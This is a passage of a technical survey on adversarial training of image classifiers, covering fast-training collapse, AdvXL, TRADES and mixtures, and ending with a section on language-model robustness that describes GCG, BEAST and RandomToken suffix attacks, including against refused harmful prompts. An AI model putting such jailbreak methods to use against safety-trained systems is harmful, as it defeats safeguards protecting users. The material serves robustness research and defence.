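A developer can't detect the collapse with the attack used in training. Even a three-step attack can miss it. On Pan's network, one measured 86% robust accuracy when ten-step PGD had already broken the network. Wong and colleagues recommend regularly running a multi-step attack on a small batch and stopping training when accuracy against that attack drops. In one of their runs that would otherwise have failed, this preserved 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended early.

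Teymourian and colleagues found an earlier sign that takes almost no extra computation to check. They compare the pixel gradients before and after the attack step, which training already computes or nearly computes. In one run, the gradients began to point in different directions about 50 batches before accuracy against one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated.

Preventing the collapse is harder. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and a single gradient step predicts the loss better over shorter distances. A random start stops preventing the collapse once the limit on the change is large enough. With a limit of 16/255, fast training reached 22.24% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ten-step training reached 30.65%.

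Later methods penalize sharp bends in the loss or adjust the size of the attack step. Some add very little computation, such as the method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which needs only 2% more than plain one-step training. But many methods work on the datasets their developers tuned them for and fail elsewhere. Teymourian and colleagues found that two established methods had less than 2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Their own method, which shortens the step when the loss bends sharply, reached 35.5% with the same settings they used everywhere. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a limit of 8/255, it reached 18.6%, compared with 0% for plain one-step training. A developer who has to search for new settings on every dataset can easily use up the compute that a one-step attack saves.

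Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to a running average of recent weights, which many training programs already keep and which often stays robust while the current weights collapse. Pan checks accuracy against ten-step PGD after every pass and resets if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, while in collapsing runs it dipped by at least 9.6 at the start. The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one pass later and left only 7.9%.

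### Cheap attacks under AutoAttack

Both Shafahi et al. and Wong et al. tested their models mainly with PGD. Pan compares the two methods under AutoAttack, using results from a shared benchmark with a limit of 8/255. The benchmark covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
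|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| Fast, with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| Pan's one-step method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Free training matches plain PGD training on the two CIFAR datasets but scores 3.5 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. Fast training comes close to PGD training on all three, though its CIFAR-10 results have a standard deviation of more than five points between runs, so a developer may need several attempts. Neither method matches multi-step training with averaged weights, and averaging adds little computation.

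Pan's method matches multi-step training in about half the time. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for multi-step training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the quickest of the strong one-step methods. Halving the time is more believable than the tenfold saving Wong and colleagues claimed, but the result rests on only three or four runs per dataset. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, which is statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One run without the reset lost its robustness on test images while its validation accuracy stayed high, and Pan's check would not have detected this.

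### Attacking only some of the images

A developer can also attack only part of the training set and train normally on the rest. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, found that this makes a model surprisingly robust even on classes that were not attacked in training. When they attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10 during training, accuracy under attack on the other nine classes rose from almost zero to 37.8%. Attacking only the cars raised it to 17.1%. Attacking classes that are hard to recognize generally helped the others more.

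Losch and colleagues found that attacking half of the individual images brought robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training, both on CIFAR-10 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They tried choosing the images that an ordinary classifier was least sure about, but a random half worked about as well and doesn't require training another classifier first. They tested with AutoAttack, mostly limiting the overall size of the change instead of the change to each colour value.

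They used seven attack steps, so an attacked image takes 17 units of computation and an unattacked one takes 3. Attacking only half the images reduces the average from 17 units to 10, a saving of 41%. With a one-step attack, the average falls only from 5 units to 4, so combining this method with fast training saves less.

### AdvXL: small images first

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvXL, a method that saves computation by limiting the most demanding training to a short final stage. The network first trains for a long stage on small images and weak attacks, then for a short one on full-size images and stronger attacks.

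They tested each way of saving compute on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, measuring accuracy against 20-step PGD. Shrinking the first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels on each side cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three quarters of each image saved as much compute but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%. Using one attack step in the first stage instead of three halved the compute with no loss of robust accuracy. Without the second stage, the network reached only 39.3%.

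With these savings, they trained a network with about 1 billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each one with its caption. A separate, pretrained language model turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the attack altered the image to weaken the match. The first stage used 5.12 billion images, counting repeats, at 84×84 pixels, with two attack steps. The network then trained with three attack steps on 38.4 million images at 224×224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336×336.

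The resulting model had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet. The attacks used in training were limited only in how far they could move each colour value, but Wang, Li and colleagues also tested the model with AutoAttack under two other limits. These were the overall distance between the original and altered images ($\ell_2$) and the sum of all the changes ($\ell_1$), which lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal.

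| Limit on the attack | Used in training | Previous best | AdvXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 for each colour value | Yes | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| $\ell_2$ distance of 2 | No | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| $\ell_1$ sum of 75 | No | 33.8% | 46.7% |

Larger networks needed more varied data to improve. When trained on ImageNet alone, a network that used about three times as much compute as the next smaller one gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy over it. Adding a collection of 13 million images to the training data increased that gain to 2.2 points.

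AdvXL reduces the compute needed per training image, but its largest model still took 12 times as much compute as the previous record holder. A mid-sized AdvXL model, trained with about two thirds of the previous record holder's compute, scored 58.3% against 20-step PGD, which is usually an easier test than AutoAttack. The two-stage schedule therefore did not clearly beat ordinary multi-step training at similar compute, and most of the record improvement came from using the savings to train a bigger model on more data.

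Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using strong attacks on full-size images throughout training would have taken about 20 times as much compute as they used. That figure fits training on 336-pixel images, which give the transformer 16 times as many patches to process as 84-pixel images. With 224-pixel images, the multiple would be about nine. They report a total of $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, but this matches a count that leaves out much of the work of each training step. The method used for the CIFAR-10 scaling laws would give about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or twice the compute used to train Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network.

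Few groups can afford such a run, and *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust image models, still notes a shortage of ready-made robust models for ImageNet. Researchers also still use models from before AdvXL. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses two large networks, each given 300 passes of three-step PGD training.

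## Ordinary accuracy lost when image classifiers are made robust

Robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers do. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or comes from current training methods.

The clearest evidence comes from pairs of networks with the same architecture and training images, one trained normally and the other adversarially. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained such pairs on four datasets and measured robust accuracy against ten-step PGD. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

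| Dataset | Limit on the attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 0.00% | 43.51% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 95.85% | 91.68% | 2.66% | 54.17% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3/255 | 93.47% | 90.33% | 7.89% | 82.25% |
| MNIST | 25.5/255 | 99.51% | 99.48% | 86.01% | 98.03% |

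Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on MNIST, where the digits are easy to tell apart. The loss on Restricted ImageNet is probably small partly because the attacker could change each colour value only slightly.

*VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, it reports the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. The robust models score, on average, 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Individual CIFAR-10 models lose between 2.2 and 15.8 points, a wider range than the 4.8 to 7.8 points given in one of the preprint's captions. One ImageNet model beats its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, but the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe, and newer recipes give better results.

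The accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary model of any design is larger on the harder datasets. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. But the gap has narrowed over time. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024 on ImageNet.

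### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, even with unlimited training data. Each input has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

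The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other.

Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by relying on the weak features, which together are more accurate than the strong one.

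An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06, or $2\eta$, moves the average from 0.03 to $-0.03$. The weak features now look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that relies on them is right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always close to $+1$ or $-1$.

A classifier could try to use both kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on how well this can work. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-e$, then

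$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is $(0.95/0.05) \times 0.01 = 0.19$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Out of 10,000 unaltered inputs, the strong feature is wrong in 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right. To do that, it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one. If an attacker reverses the weak features on every input, the 9,500 inputs with a correct strong feature look just like the earlier 500. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but now they are wrong, so it gets at most 20% of the 9,500 right, or 1,900 out of 10,000.

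The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have up to 76% robust accuracy, and one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. More training examples made the classifier robust in Schmidt and colleagues' two-class problem, but here they would only help it learn more precisely how useful the weak features are.

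Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in simple linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to features weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave no weight to features below a certain strength. When the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on more and more of the weak features, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell. These experiments suggest that ordinary models use weak features, but they don't prove that a classifier of photographs must use them to be accurate.

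### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, the loss function that Bartoldson and colleagues later used for their scaling laws. TRADES starts from the fact that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may already misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify the image correctly until the attacker changes it.

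TRADES has a term for each kind of failure:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f(x), f(x+\delta))\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the outputs on the unaltered and attacked images, so it penalizes the model for changing its output under attack. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the balance between them. The second term doesn't depend on the correct label, so developers can also compute it for unlabelled images. For the same reason, a model that gives every image the same output avoids the penalty, so too large a weight on this term can make the model less useful.

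To compute the second term, the computer runs PGD to find the change to the image that alters the output most. It first adds tiny random noise, because the two outputs are identical at the unaltered image, so the gradient is zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. They tested each model against 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255.

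| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

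A better training method can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues in the same test. Some of the accuracy lost under the older method was therefore avoidable. Raising the weight to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.61% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.92%. An ordinarily trained network of the same design scored 95.29% on clean images.

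### The case against current training methods

Yang and colleagues argue that the proof by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to common image datasets. In that proof, the two classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either. Yang and colleagues checked for overlap in real data by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, where distance means the largest difference in any single colour value.

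On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 54/255 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack limit. Test images are at least 56/255 from any training image of another class. The other three datasets also have gaps of more than twice the attack limit, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

Such a gap guarantees that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. A hypothetical classifier could store every possible image of each class and assign a new image to the class with the nearest member. If two classes are at least 54/255 apart, an attacker who moves an image by 8/255 leaves it at most 8/255 from its own class and at least 46/255 from the other, so the classifier's answer can't change. The classifier's underlying function is also smooth, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the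 output.

No developer has a list of every possible image, so the proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gap only between images in the datasets, and closer pairs may exist outside them. Tsipras and colleagues had also pointed out that a network may rely on weak features even when a perfect classifier exists. In Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, some attacks within 8/255 turned an image of a horse into one that people took for a dog, so an image can be far from every dog in the dataset and still look like a dog after a small change.

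Yang and colleagues found that robust training makes networks smoother, but that these networks do much worse on new images than on their training images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images and 93.45% of attacked ones. Most of the loss appeared on test images, where the network classified only 83.51% of unaltered images and 43.51% of attacked ones correctly.

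They tried to reduce this difference with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES model's robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, compared with 96.66% for the best ordinary model. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where the most robust model gained 3.7 points of robust accuracy but still scored about nine points below the ordinary model on clean images. Poor performance on new images is clearly part of the problem, but dropout did not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy.

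A shortage of training data may explain much of the remaining loss of accuracy. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies linear classifiers for classes with a gap between them, so that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. The number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy does not have to grow with the number of input values, but the number needed for robustness can. A dataset may therefore have a gap between its classes and still contain too few examples to learn the robust classifier.

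### Extra data and the trade-off

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how adding correct training examples can increase ordinary error when data is limited. In its simplest example, a model predicts a number by multiplying three features by three weights and adding the results. When several sets of weights fit the data, the model uses the smallest weights.

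Suppose the true weights of the first two features are 4 and 0. The only training example contains just the third feature, so the model learns the third weight correctly and sets the other two to 0. Then the developer adds an example in which the first two features are 1 and the third is 0. The smallest weights that produce the correct answer of 4 are 2 and 2. This halves the error in the first weight, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 2.

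This can make the model better or worse, depending on how large each feature tends to be. If the square of the first feature averages 1 and the square of the second averages 10, the expected squared error rises from $1 \times 4^2 = 16$ to $1 \times 2^2 + 10 \times 2^2 = 44$. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit, and the harm would disappear.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, may reconcile the two results. In that work, the loss for weak attacks first grows with more data, then shrinks and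 finally disappears. For strong attacks that can change what an input really is, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested robust self-training, the method Carmon and colleagues used, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra images for adversarial training. They measured its effect on ordinary and robust accuracy, using one network design and the same 500,000 extra images.

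| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD training, the extra images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points. The same images also raised the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy, to 96.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between the two classifiers was therefore 4.6 points with the extra images, down from 7.9 without them. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the loss completely in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum, but only if the training labels contain no errors and the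 supply of unlabelled data is unlimited.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of attack. For small rotations and shifts of the image, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Rotated and shifted photographs are also useful as ordinary training examples.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes another explanation, Nakkiran's argument that a robust classifier may need to be more complex than an ordinary one, so a model that is too simple loses accuracy when it becomes robust. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, since large networks can fit even random labels. The 2026 paper also describes a proof that, as the change an attacker can make to an image shrinks towards zero, adversarial training converges to a classifier with the lowest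 possible ordinary error. If several classifiers tie, it selects one with the shortest boundary between the classes. Any unavoidable loss must therefore depend on how large a change the attacker can make.

Tsipras and colleagues have shown that some problems force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is one of them. Nobody has trained a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the benchmark's images either, although Yang and colleagues have shown that one should exist. The gains from extra data suggest that much of the early loss in accuracy was avoidable. A developer with a fixed dataset and training method still has to choose how much weight to give robustness relative to accuracy, as in TRADES.

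### Combining an ordinary and a robust model

Developers can also avoid asking one network to do both jobs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run an ordinary and a robust classifier on the same image and mix the probabilities they give to each class:

$$P(\text{class}) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{class}) + \alpha\,P_{\text{robust}}(\text{class})$$

This works because robust models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust model's weight $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the ordinary model always puts all its probability on one class. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the robust model wrongly assigns 45% to dog and 35% to cat, while the ordinary model assigns 100% to cat. The mixture then gives cat $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.61$ and dog $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$.

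An attacker alters another cat photograph so that the ordinary model chooses "dog". The robust model gives 90% to cat and 5% to dog. The mixture gives 54% to cat and 43% to dog, so its answer is still right. The robust model's weight $\alpha$ has to be at least one half because an attacker can usually make the ordinary model completely confident in a wrong answer. If the ordinary model had more than half the weight, the mixture would then always give that wrong answer too.

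Bai and colleagues improve the mixture by adjusting the robust model's scores to widen the gap between its confident and uncertain answers. The adjustment has only three parameters, and a developer can use it to combine existing models without retraining them. On CIFAR-100, the adjusted mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than the best single robust model's, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. The operator can also change the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training, but has to run both networks on every image.

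A mixture of an ordinary and a robust network needs careful testing because its calculations can block the gradients that an attack relies on, making it look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore used attacks adapted to their design as well as AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap to the best ordinary classifier, 4.27 points, is also such a mixture.

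### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in *VanillaBench* date from 2024 or earlier. A 2025 vision transformer by Wu and colleagues has 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any of the benchmark's models for the 8/255 limit and 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. It uses only one network, unlike a mixture. Its robust accuracy is 74.97%, just below the 75.28% listed for the benchmark's most robust model, whose score fell when researchers adapted the attack to that model.

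Other recent work mostly seeks a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on a mixture of unaltered images and attacks of several sizes. One of its CIFAR-10 networks scored 94.19% on clean images, about two points below an ordinary network of the same design, and 48.27% against attacks at the usual limit of 8/255. Doubling the weight on unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered robust accuracy to 46.63%. The first version's clean accuracy is slightly higher than the 93.68% of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, but its robust accuracy is about 25 points lower.

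*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. The remaining loss is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the most robust model in *VanillaBench* has 75.13% clean accuracy and the best ordinary model has 96.08%.

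## Language-model classifiers: how the cost changes with model size

The most robust image classifiers are large, but a bigger language model is not reliably harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, many of which were adversarially trained. Most were classifiers that choose between two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". An attack's success is easy to measure on a classifier because every input has a correct label, whereas someone has to judge whether a chat model's reply was harmful. Even the smallest classifier did well on most of the tasks before any attack, so the researchers could compare models of very different sizes.

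### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of open models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models, which here range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are newer and more capable. To make a classifier, the researchers replaced the model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of the task.

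The table gives the lowest accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest Pythia models on unaltered inputs.

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
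| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the models barely learned the last two tasks. In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether they answered. The researchers attacked only the questions that a model had refused at first.

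All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the prompt. RandomToken adds ten random tokens and keeps trying new ones until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. GCG also adds ten tokens. In each iteration, it uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. At each step, it extends each of its seven best unfinished strings in seven ways and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49. GCG needs white-box access, while the other two need only the model's outputs.

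The resulting strings look like nonsense. In one example, an automatic notice about a failed download ends with words such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A person would still see that the email isn't spam.

### The effect of size alone

Howe and colleagues first attacked classifiers that had no adversarial training. On IMDB, ten iterations of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no clear difference.

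The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Howe and colleagues found that larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam. They suspect that small Qwen2.5 models gained some robustness from their training data, much of which larger models had written.

Larger models were consistently more robust only on StrongREJECT. But the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had already gone through safety training, so this result doesn't show that size helps without such training. The smallest chat model also refused only about 56% of the harmful questions before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest.

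Extra compute helped the attacker much more predictably. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on attacking one input, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, the task and the attack. The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ gives the odds of success, and ten times the compute multiplies those odds by $10^a$. As an illustration, suppose $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With ten times the compute it succeeds about 9% of the time, and with a hundred times about 50%.

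A smaller $a$ means the attacker gains less from extra compute. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the study, the speaker says larger models start more robust and also have shallower slopes. The paper describes this as a common pattern with exceptions. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, model size hardly affected how much GCG gained from more compute. When the researchers attacked the Pythia spam classifiers with BEAST, extra compute helped more against larger models.

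These comparisons measure the attacker's compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute. Pretraining a Pythia model took about $6 \times 300$ billion $= 1.8 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per parameter, whatever the model's size. The compute for one attack iteration also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A given number of iterations therefore takes the same share of pretraining compute at every model size, but more FLOPs on a larger model.

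### The training loop

Adversarial training started from the finished classifiers and proceeded in rounds:

1. The computer attacks 200 examples from the training set, using the current model, and adds them to a pool of attacked examples.
2. It puts together 1,000 training examples from the pool and the original, unaltered data.
3. It trains the model on them and saves a copy, called a checkpoint, for later testing.

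In the first round, the 1,000 examples consist of 200 attacked and 800 unaltered ones. The number of attacked examples rises by 200 each round until it reaches 800 in the fourth, and then stays there. From the fifth round on, the pool holds more examples than are needed, so sampling favours recent ones and those on which the model does badly. Training therefore reuses some old attacks, whereas image classifiers usually train on a fresh attack for every batch.

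As the model improves, weak attacks stop fooling it, so training on them helps little. Howe and colleagues therefore increased GCG from 8 iterations at the start of training to 64 at the end.

The attacks take up most of the compute. One GCG iteration takes 2 units to find the gradient and 128 to test the candidates, if one unit is a forward pass over the whole prompt. Training on one example takes 3 units. With 8 iterations per attack, a round takes

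$$200 \times 8 \times 130 = 208{,}000 \text{ units for the attacks}$$

$$1{,}000 \times 3 = 3{,}000 \text{ units for the training}$$

With 64 iterations, the attacks take about 1.66 million units. Storing the calculations for the unchanged beginning of the prompt avoids much of this work, but finding the attacks still takes far more compute than training on them. In ten-step training of image classifiers, the attack takes 20 of 23 units. GCG takes much more compute because it tests many replacement tokens in every iteration.

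The researchers gave smaller models more rounds to keep total compute roughly similar across sizes. The smallest Pythia models had 60 rounds, a one-billion-parameter model had 8, and the largest had 5.

### Fewer examples but more compute

On several tasks, adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers typically lose several points. The attack here adds a string of nonsense, which a model can probably learn to ignore without giving up anything useful.

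Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds and with fewer training examples, but they used more FLOPs in total. A model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much compute per example, so it would have to learn from a tenth as many examples to keep the total the same. The larger models did not reduce the number of examples enough to offset their higher compute per example.

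The training schedule may partly explain why larger models needed fewer examples. By its fifth round, the smallest model had trained on attacks of at most about 13 iterations, while a model trained for only five rounds in total had reached 64. Large models therefore trained on stronger attacks in each round, which could have reduced the number of rounds they needed.

### Transfer to other attacks

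A developer rarely knows which attack will come, so Howe and colleagues also tested their models on attacks that were not part of training.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Models of every size are more robust |
| GCG | BEAST | Models of every size are more robust |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models improve somewhat, large ones much less |
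| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG 90% of the way through | Large models keep most of their robustness, while small ones improve slowly or stop improving |
| GCG at the end of the prompt | GCG at the start | No model is reliably protected |

Training against GCG, the stronger attack, protected the models from RandomToken, but training against RandomToken protected them poorly from GCG. It reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, so they were still easy to fool. The researchers suspect that small models benefited from seeing any strange text at the end of a prompt, and that large models needed examples of more sophisticated attacks.

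Large models stayed robust better than small ones when the string moved to a point shortly before the end, but the task also mattered. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, kept its robustness on Spam, though not on the harder Harmless task.

Training on strings at the end of the prompt gave no model reliable protection against strings at the start. The evidence for this is thinner, since the researchers had enough compute for only one run of this test on Spam. Changing a string at the start changes the model's calculations for all the text after it, so the attack program can't reuse earlier work and each attack takes more compute to generate. A developer who wants protection against these strings would probably have to train on them, which would increase the compute needed for the defence too.

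### How the attacker's cost rises with the defender's

Adversarial training forces attackers to work harder, but how much harder depends on how much the defender spends. For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic and show compute as a share of pretraining. A straight line on such a plot means that

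$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's compute per input, $D$ the defender's total compute for adversarial training, $s$ the slope of the line and $c$ a constant for that model.

If the slope is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute an attacker needs, and if it is below 1, the attacker's compute less than doubles. At a hypothetical slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the attacker's by $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$, and increasing it 100 times multiplies the attacker's by only 10.

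Howe and colleagues report that the measured slopes were below 1 at every model size, which means the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. They plot the lines but don't give the value of each slope, so the paper has no precise figure for how much the attacker gains. They also found that the slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

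The 2% target makes the lines somewhat uncertain. The researchers tested each model on 500 inputs, so a success rate of 2% means about ten successful attacks. The rate also jumps from one iteration to the next, and they estimated where it reaches 2% by drawing a straight line between neighbouring results.

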